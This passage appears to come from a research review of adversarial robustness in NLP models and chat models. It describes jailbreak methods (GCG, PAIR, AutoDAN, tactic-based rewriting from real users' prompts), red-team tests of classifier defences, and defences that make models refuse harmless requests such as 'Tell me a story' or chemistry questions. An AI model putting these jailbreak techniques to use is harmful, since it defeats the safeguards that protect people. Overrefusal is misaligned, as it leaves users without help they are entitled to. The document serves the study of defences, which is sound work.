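The last row of that table casts doubt on the claim that training on word swaps is harmful. A model that had learned nothing useful should score about 33%, so a model that scores 7% must be giving wrong answers systematically. The experiment may have encoded the three labels incorrectly, or the model may have learned to reverse its judgements because many training examples paired a sentence with a label that no longer fitted. In either case, the 24.1% on round 1 is poor evidence about word-substitution training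 in general.

TextFooler's labels were correct in only 51% of the examples that the team judged, but in Mozes and colleagues' experiment it kept the original sentiment of film reviews in 93% of its successful attacks. Inference problems are more fragile because they often depend on an exact name or fact. For instance, TextFooler changed a sentence naming Hira Singh Khatri as a film's director into one naming "Hira Seng Khatri" as its "headmaster". The new sentence no longer follows from the passage but is still labelled as if it does. The judging rules were also strict, since any misspelt name counted as a different person.

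The experiment had no filter to remove mislabelled examples, so it can't separate the effect of swapping words from the effect of training on wrong labels.

The hate-speech experiment gives TextFooler a fairer test. The data came from four rounds of collection. In the first, people wrote ordinary examples. In each later round, they wrote texts that fooled the current classifier, then edited each text so that its correct label changed. Sinha and colleagues trained on the first two rounds, generated new examples from the second, and tested on rounds 2 to 4. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

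| Synthetic examples added | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Controlled exploration | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Here, training on word swaps made almost no difference. It helped slightly on round 2, where people had made similar small edits, and results on the later rounds changed by at most 0.02.

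The evidence for imitation is also weaker on this task. Direct imitation helped a great deal on round 2 but not on later rounds. Controlled exploration gained 0.02 on each later round, about one standard error. The team nevertheless writes that both methods improved results on the later rounds.

All the later attacks were fixed sets from earlier projects, so nobody wrote new attacks against the improved classifiers. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers might adapt to these classifiers.

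### How many human examples the method needs

To find out how much human data direct imitation needs, the team trained its generator on smaller samples of the first round:

| Human examples used by the generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 28.9 |
| 500 | 37.1 | 30.8 | 32.6 |
| 1,024 | 42.7 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| 8,192 | 44.5 | 36.6 | 36.6 |
| All 16,946 | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.1 |

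When the generator was trained on about a thousand human attacks, the classifier beat the baseline by 4 points on round 2 and nearly 7 on round 3. Sinha and colleagues conclude that around a thousand human attacks are enough to improve robustness. But the classifier had already trained on the entire first round in every case, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a project that had collected only a thousand attacks.

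The number of generated examples is also uncertain. The description of this experiment gives it as 10,000, but in a separate experiment that varied the number, 10,000 examples gave accuracies of 41.8%, 32.3% and 36.3% on the three rounds, and it took 850,000 to reach the 48.2% in the table's last row. Doubling that number lowered accuracy on all three rounds. If 850,000 is correct, the method needs about 50 synthetic examples for every human one.

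### Which synthetic examples are useful

Sinha and colleagues found that three common measures of an attack did not predict which examples would make good training data. These measures were how often the attack fools a model, how well it preserves the correct label, and how closely its output resembles real attacks.

Direct imitation was much more useful for training than TextFooler, even though TextFooler did better on three other measures. TextFooler's correctly labelled examples fooled the baseline 98% of the time, compared with 87% for direct imitation, 88% for controlled exploration and 67% for the human attacks in round 2. TextFooler also preserved labels better than direct imitation did, and its examples were closer to the round 2 attacks on an automatic measure of similarity between collections of text.

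Similarity can mislead. TextFooler changes only a few words of a human attack, so the result closely resembles human writing even if the change has made the label wrong. The similarity measure compares collections of text, so it can't detect wrong labels.

The statistical evidence is thin, however. Sinha and colleagues report that none of the correlations between these measures and later accuracy was significant, but most rest on only a few methods. One of them also seems to have the wrong p-value. The correlation between attack success and accuracy on round 1 is −0.98, with a reported p-value of 0.20. Their other scores reproduce this correlation from four sets of examples: the human attacks, TextFooler's and the two imitations. With four data points, the p-value for a correlation $r$ is

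$$p = 1 - |r|,$$

which gives 0.02. Examples that fooled the model more often were therefore significantly *less* useful, by the usual threshold. But the result depends almost entirely on TextFooler, whose training run may have gone wrong.

A high success rate doesn't seem to guarantee useful training data, but it may still be relevant. Attacks that look very different can still share a defence. In an image example mentioned in the paper, training digit classifiers on examples generated by projected gradient descent also made them more robust to an attack that uses no gradients.

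### Tests with only automatic attacks

Despite these doubts about word-substitution attacks, researchers still use them as the main test of many defences. For example, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, tested their method on TextFooler and two other automatic attacks that change words or letters. The method, PuRe, needs no adversarial examples. It takes the matrix $X$ of word vectors from a model's last layer, finds the dominant direction $v_1$ in it, and removes that direction:

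$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^{\top}.$$

The idea is that an attacker has fewer weak spots to exploit if no single direction dominates. The experiment also included three older defences. Averaged over six classification tasks, BERT-base's accuracy was:

| Defence | No attack | Under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8 | 10.7 |
| Projected gradient descent on word vectors | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| FreeLB | 90.5 | 19.0 |
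| InfoBERT | 90.8 | 15.8 |
| PuRe | 88.1 | 36.2 |

Training on shifted word vectors doubled the model's accuracy under a word-swap attack that uses no gradients, while barely changing its accuracy on unaltered text. By this test, the training carries over to word swaps, although the model still failed on most attacked texts.

InfoBERT did better than FreeLB on AddSent's distractor sentences but worse on TextFooler's word swaps. The two comparisons used different base models, which may account for some of the difference, but they give little reason to assume that the best defence against word swaps will also be the best against human-designed distractors. PuRe's lead over the other defences is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle text that people write.

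### Changes that Wikipedia editors made

People also change text without trying to fool a model. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, collected such changes from Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages. They compared each version of an article with the one before it and picked out the paragraphs that an editor had modified. If the edited version of a SQuAD passage still contained the answer to at least one question, they replaced the original with it and kept the questions the same.

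The editors knew nothing about the models, so their edits are not human-crafted adversarial examples in the usual sense. An edit can still distract a model by accident. One passage listed notable graduates of the University of Chicago, including Jon Corzine, a former CEO of Goldman Sachs. An editor added more financiers, one of whom had been the bank's chief operating officer. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had studied there, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 3 model changed their answer from Corzine to the former chief operating officer.

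Most edits did little harm. None of the 16 models, which came from the BERT family and its successors, lost more than about 1.5% of its overall F1. Wu and colleagues therefore built two harder sets from the questions that these models got wrong after an edit, with 234 questions in the SQuAD 1.1 format and 442 in the SQuAD 2.0 format.

They then retrained six models on the original SQuAD data together with thousands of passages that editors had changed. Averaged over the six models, the F1 scores on the two harder sets changed as follows:

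| Average change in F1 after retraining | Unedited passages | Edited passages |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 set | −2.4 | +0.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 set | −1.4 | +2.8 |

On the first set, the gap between unedited and edited passages shrank mainly because the models got worse at the unedited ones. BERT-large and RoBERTa-large also lost about three points on the edited passages. The benefit was clearer on the second set, where all six models improved on edited passages.

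Wu and colleagues also retrained models on 13 kinds of synthetic change, such as random typing errors, scanning errors, deleted words and synonyms. None of these changes used a gradient or targeted a particular model. Training on them generally helped models handle the editors' changes too, sometimes more than training on real edits did. The weakest model, DistilBERT, benefited most, and larger models less.

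The gains suggest that machine-made training data can help with human changes, even though a random typing error has little in common with an editor's rewording, but they are hard to interpret because of how the team chose the test questions. For each pair of passages, they even decided which version to call the "original" by which order produced more failures. As with Bartolo and colleagues' questions, some of those failures would have been accidents of a particular training run that almost any retraining could remove. Comparing the results with those of models retrained on unchanged SQuAD data would show how much the synthetic changes themselves contributed.

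### Inserted text and models that assign scores

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tests training on shifted word vectors more directly. It covers three kinds of model that score text. A retriever searches a large collection for passages that match a query, a reranker sorts the best candidates, and a reward model rates answers from a chat model. An attack on such a model is easy to define because an irrelevant text should never outscore a relevant one.

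Some of their attacks swapped letters or words. HotFlip used gradients to choose the swaps, while another attack took plausible replacements from a language model, without gradients. Other attacks inserted text. One added an unrelated sentence to a good passage or answer, and succeeded if the score went up. Another added the search query itself to an irrelevant passage, much as AddSent adds a sentence that resembles the question.

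Tamber and colleagues trained separate models against each kind of change. Their training on shifted word vectors resembled the 2019 method, except that each shift started from a random point. For swaps and inserted sentences, they compared the score $s$ of a text $x$ with that of its altered version $x'$ and added a penalty,

$$w \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2,$$

which is zero unless the change raises the score. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the training.

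The table shows the success rate of inserted sentences and the average number of edits an attacker needed to make the reward model prefer a bad answer. More edits mean a more robust model.

| Training | Inserted sentence, retriever (%) | Inserted sentence, reranker (%) | Inserted sentence, reward model (%) | HotFlip edits, reward model | Language-model edits, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
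| Ordinary | 31.2 | 21.1 | 2.33 | 94 | 49 |
| Random letter and word changes | 29.5 | 23.0 | 1.79 | 176 | 71 |
| HotFlip | 30.2 | 21.8 | 2.04 | 258 | 76 |
| Shifted word vectors | 28.2 | 20.1 | 1.99 | 123 | 66 |
| Inserted text | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 142 | 74 |
| Paraphrases | 29.6 | 21.1 | 2.23 | 118 | 61 |
| All except paraphrases | 10.4 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 272 | 83 |

Training on shifted word vectors removed 10% of the successful insertions for the retriever, 5% for the reranker and 15% for the reward model, close to the modest error reductions the same kind of training had brought on AddSent. Training on inserted text removed 67% for the retriever and 99% for both the reranker and the reward model.

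Stronger training on shifted vectors made inserted sentences less successful against the retriever, but it had little effect on the reranker and did not help the reward model. Training on shifted vectors also did little against inserted queries, whose success rate fell only from 4.3% to 4.0% against the retriever and rose from 3.1% to 3.3% against the reranker. Training on inserted text lowered these rates to 1.7% and 0.03%, respectively.

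The defences carried over better between different kinds of word swap. After HotFlip training, an attack that used a language model and no gradients needed 76 edits to fool the reward model, up from 49. The attack still succeeded on 97% of the answers, but it was allowed a very large search of up to 512 steps, with 256 candidates at each.

Training on inserted text also improved the reward model's robustness to swaps more than training on shifted vectors did. It made the reranker slightly more vulnerable to swaps, so protection in this direction isn't reliable either. Combining the methods gave the broadest protection, and the retriever and reranker trained this way also scored slightly better on ordinary searches than the undefended ones.

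The team sampled the inserted sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages rather than writing them to fool these models. It then placed them at the start, middle or end of a text or had a language model work them in. The test sentences were new, but the team inserted them the same way as in training, which gives that training an advantage, as AddSentDiverse had on AddSent. A person who designed a sentence for a particular passage might expose weaknesses that random sentences don't.

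Tamber and colleagues tested the reward models against an opponent that adapts, a chat model that trains to earn high scores from a reward model and can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. They trained some chat models with ordinary reward models and others with reward models that had received the combined training, then had another language model compare the answers. The chat models trained with the defended reward models won about 46% of the comparisons and lost 39% to 43%. The benefit was small but statistically significant. Because the defended models received all the kinds of training together, the experiment can't show how much the gradient-based kinds contributed.

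## Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, 2024 to 2026

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. A model can fail by giving a correct, detailed answer to one of these requests. A prompt that gets round the training is called a jailbreak, and a defence succeeds if the model still refuses when given one.

Jailbreaks also come in gradient-based and readable forms. The best-known gradient-based attack, GCG, works a little like HotFlip. It uses the gradient to choose tokens for a mostly gibberish string that it adds to the request. People write jailbreaks in ordinary language, and attacks such as PAIR imitate these by having one language model write and revise prompts for another. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measured perplexity, which is higher for text to which a language model assigns a lower probability. Successful attacks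 on one model had a perplexity of 4,063 with GCG and 9.4 with PAIR.

A model can resist every attack by refusing every request, so we also need to measure how many harmless requests it still answers. A model shows a form of overstability if it refuses "Tell me how to kill a linux process" because the wording resembles a violent request.

### Shifting the words of a harmful request

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted embedding-space training to chat models. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $\hat y$ and a safe reply $y$, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that". The attacker looks for the shift that makes the harmful reply most likely:

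$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)$$

$f_\theta$ is the model's probability for a reply, and $\delta_i$ is the shift in the $i$-th token's vector. For most of the 7-billion-parameter models, the limit $\epsilon$ on each shift was 5% of the average vector length, and every token's vector could shift by that much at once. The 2019 training on SQuAD shifted the whole input by 1% of its vector length.

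Their main method, CAT, then minimises the average of

$$-\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) + \log f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u).$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under the shift, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third keeps the model useful by training it on ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ with no shift. Without this term, the model could satisfy the other two by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

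A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model with its original version $f_0$ and minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.25$, the last fraction is 2, so the training target is to multiply the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Training penalises larger increases, which keeps the model from drifting too far towards refusing everything.

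CAT and CAPO need much less computation than a defence that searches for words. An earlier defence, R2D2, trained on GCG strings, and each step of its search ran the model on 512 candidate strings to find the best one. CAT and CAPO shift vectors instead, and these don't have to match real words, so the attack can move them along the gradient. One training attack took 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Over the whole training run, CAPO needed about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times fewer.

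### Gibberish strings and readable prompts

Xhonneux and colleagues tested each model on 40 harmful requests. The table gives percentages before and after training. AutoDAN is an automatic attack that evolves new versions of jailbreaks people wrote.

| Model and method | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, CAT | 70, 5 | 12.5, 5 | 27.5, 15 | 100, 100 |
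| Gemma, CAPO | 70, 17.5 | 12.5, 5 | 27.5, 12.5 | 100, 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25, 5 | 12.5, 2.5 | 40, 40 | 97.5, 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25, 0 | 12.5, 0 | 40, 0 | 97.5, 90 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5, 17.5 | 65, 0 | 90, 77.5 | 100, 100 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75, 5 | 60, 0 | 87.5, 10 | 100, 99 |
| Llama 2, CAT | 42.5, 5 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 97.5, 95 |

CAT, which trains a model on shifted vectors, removed between 80% and 93% of the successes of GCG's gradient-found strings on every model. Its effect on PAIR, which uses another language model to write and revise prompts, ranged from no reduction in successes on Phi-3-Mini to an 89% reduction on Zephyr. The defence therefore carried over reliably to GCG, but much less reliably to PAIR.

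The 10% in the table is a rough figure, because each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points and PAIR writes different prompts each time it runs. *MixAT* (2025) ran PAIR three times against the published CAT version of Zephyr, and the attack succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5% of requests.

Xhonneux and colleagues also reworded the harmful requests in a different tone, which is closer to a simple human edit. CAT reduced their success rate from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral and from 25% to 10% on Phi-3-Mini, the two models on which it had done little against PAIR. They caution that the automatic judge marked some harmful answers to these requests as safe.

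The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under shifted vectors and under GCG, and suggests that testing with shifted vectors, which takes less compute, could replace testing with GCG. The p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was calculated from only four models. Both attacks are also gradient-based, so a model that does well on shifted vectors could still be vulnerable to readable prompts.

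The results for R2D2 show why models should also be tested on harmless requests. GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but the model answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests and refused even "Tell me a story". It had apparently learned to refuse commands phrased like the harmful ones in its training data.

### Shifting hidden activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the shifts deeper in the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers that each layer passes on are its hidden activations. If $h$ is the part of the model up to some layer and $g$ the rest, latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for

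$$\delta = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, \hat y\big)$$

and then trains the model to give the safe reply under that shift. The team shifted activations at four layers together, with a separate limit for each. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so that shifts there might help remove the harmful behaviour itself, whatever wording triggers it.

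To preserve usefulness, they either mixed in ordinary conversations or penalised the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on such conversations. The penalty usually worked better, and they used it for Llama 3:

| Training of Llama 3 8B | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7% | 8.9% | 100% |
| More refusal training, no shifts | 3.9% | 14.3% | 100% |
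| Refusal training with shifted vectors and activations | 0.9% | 3.3% | 99.8% |

Refusal training without shifts made the model much more resistant to GCG but slightly less resistant to PAIR. Adding the shifts cut each attack's remaining successes by 77%, so here the benefit carried over fully to readable prompts. It also took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%. Because this version of the model combined two kinds of shift, the table can't show how much shifting the hidden activations contributed.

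These success rates aren't comparable with those in other papers. *MixAT* measured PAIR's success against the original Llama 3 at 67.5%, compared with 8.9% here, but the papers used different requests and automatic judges. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the answers their judge classified as successful jailbreaks were false positives.

They also tried to jailbreak the defended Llama 3 by hand. They found it relatively difficult, but some prompts worked. They give no success rate.

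### Shifting the words of a paraphrase

The method in *MixAT* combines shifted vectors with readable text. A language model first rewrites a harmful request in one of 40 persuasive styles. The training then shifts the vectors of the rewritten request, so that it covers

$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in R(x),\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \epsilon\},$$

where $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$. About half the training batches use paraphrases in this way, and the others shift the original requests. This lets the training reach text far from the original request while keeping each shift small.

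The researchers compared the method with CAT, LAT, R2D2 and training on the paraphrases alone. Their tests included jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online. The "any attack" column counts the requests for which at least one of seven kinds of prompt, including the plain request, succeeded. The last column shows results on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to catch models that refuse too much.

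| Training | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Human-written prompts' success (%) | Any attack (%) | XSTest requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, no defence | 85 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0 | 7.5 | 45 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Zephyr, CAT | 12.5 | 55 | 0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr, LAT with KL penalty | 45 | 85 | 80 | 97.5 | 93.2 |
| Zephyr, paraphrases only | 55 | 15 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
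| Zephyr, MixAT | 12.5 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3, no defence | 47.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 90 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3, CAT | 7.5 | 70 | 5 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3, published LAT model | 0 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3, paraphrases only | 52.5 | 22.5 | 40 | 70 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3, MixAT | 22.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 25 | 40.0 |

CAT's training included no human-written jailbreaks, but it cut their success rate from 100% to 0% on Zephyr and from 82.5% to 5% on Llama 3. On two larger Qwen models, the rate fell from 100% to 2.5% and 0%. By these figures alone, training on shifted vectors carried over to human-written prompts far better than it had to AddSent. It also protected Zephyr and Llama 3 against these prompts better than training on readable paraphrases did.

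CAT also made the models refuse about half of the XSTest requests, so some of the protection probably comes from refusing anything that looks suspicious. A reading-comprehension model has no equivalent shortcut, because it is scored on finding the right answer. The human-written prompts were also a fixed collection from before the defence existed, whereas PAIR could revise its prompts based on the defended model's replies. PAIR still succeeded on 55% and 70% of requests, and people who could revise their prompts too might have done as well or better.

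Training R2D2 on strings found by gradient search stopped GCG attacks completely, but human-written prompts still succeeded 45% of the time.

MixAT did much better than CAT on the "any attack" rate, which counts all the attacks together, and it remained vulnerable mostly to GCG. Adding some GCG strings to its training lowered the rate to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3, but raised the cost of training Zephyr from about $11 to $80. The researchers say MixAT's "any attack" rate is below 20%, but that isn't true of the basic version on Llama 3.

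They also tried generating all the training attacks in advance against the undefended model. On Llama 3, this raised the "any attack" rate from 25% to 52.5%. As in the 20-round experiment with human writers, the automatic attacks were more useful for training when they were adapted to the model as it improved.

It is harder to estimate how often the training makes a model wrongly refuse requests. Three training runs of MixAT on Zephyr gave the same "any attack" rate, 12.5%, but the resulting models answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests. The researchers don't know why over-refusal varied so much when the protection was the same.

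### Training on tactics from real users

*WildTeaming at Scale* starts with examples that people actually typed. As in the earlier work on imitating human attackers, a language model expands them into a larger training set.

1. *Collect prompts.* The researchers searched two large collections of chatbot conversations for harmful prompts that got past a lightly trained model, and found about 16,850. Nobody had asked these users to test the chatbots.
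2. *Identify tactics.* They read about 200 prompts and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then looked for these and for new ones in the full set. It found about 105,000 uses of tactics, which the team grouped into 5,688 clusters.
3. *Write new prompts.* A language model rewrites a plain harmful request using several tactics at a time. Two filters remove results that have drifted off the topic or become harmless.

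The resulting training set, WildJailbreak, has 262,000 pairs of prompts and replies. It contains plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised with the tactics, and harmless requests that resemble each kind. The harmless requests address overstability, because a model can't fit them by refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak.

The team reports that all four parts of the data helped. Training on only plain or only disguised requests gave some protection against the other kind, but training on both worked best. More safety data brought steady improvements without reducing general ability.

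The users' prompts also contained more tactics than the imitations, averaging 6.3 per prompt compared with 4.6 for PAIR. In total, the users' prompts contained 5,688 distinct tactics and PAIR's contained 162, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because the team examined only 400 PAIR prompts.

### Classifiers tested by paid attackers

Fixed prompts can't show what people would do against a defended model. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, found that expert testers succeeded much more often than automated attacks against the same defences. But the experts had several turns of conversation and the automated attacks only one, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap is due to human authorship and how much to the extra turns.

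Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a much larger human test of a different kind of defence. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) paired a chat model with two classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and the other to check the reply as the model writes it. If either detects harmful content, the system blocks the exchange.

The training starts with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes examples of both kinds. Other programs then translate and paraphrase them, and generate attacks from descriptions of known jailbreak tactics. The training uses human knowledge about attacks but no gradient-based changes to the input.

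The company invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions. Payments reached $15,000 per report and totalled $95,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Nine contained answers to more than six at that level. The best attacks mostly exploited the automatic scoring, so some of their answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

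The prototype that provided this protection would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked about 95% of automatically generated attacks that used tactics absent from its training, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. But no human testers attacked it directly, so the strong result against people and the low refusal rate came from different systems.

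Further testing found attacks that looked harmless to a classifier given only the prompt or only the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with one that takes both as input. To reduce computation, they then added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

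In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chat model's own hidden activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combines their scores:

$$z = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The final version takes about a fortieth of the compute to run that the original single classifier, which read both prompt and reply, did. Paid testers tried to get each system to answer eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

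| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate, but one vulnerability is very little evidence. At the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and if attempts were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the payments and questions changed between tests. Across the newer designs, testers found eight vulnerabilities in nearly a million attempts, which is stronger evidence that these designs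 are better.

Refusing one request in 2,000 is a small inconvenience on average, but it may be a larger one for some users. Most traffic has nothing to do with weapons, and Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals on chemistry questions. People who ask about chemistry for ordinary reasons probably receive a large share of the refusals.

The result also depends on who tests the system. No paid tester found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the payment programme did, with substantial effort and help from automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many hours this took, or whether the same experts attacked the final version.
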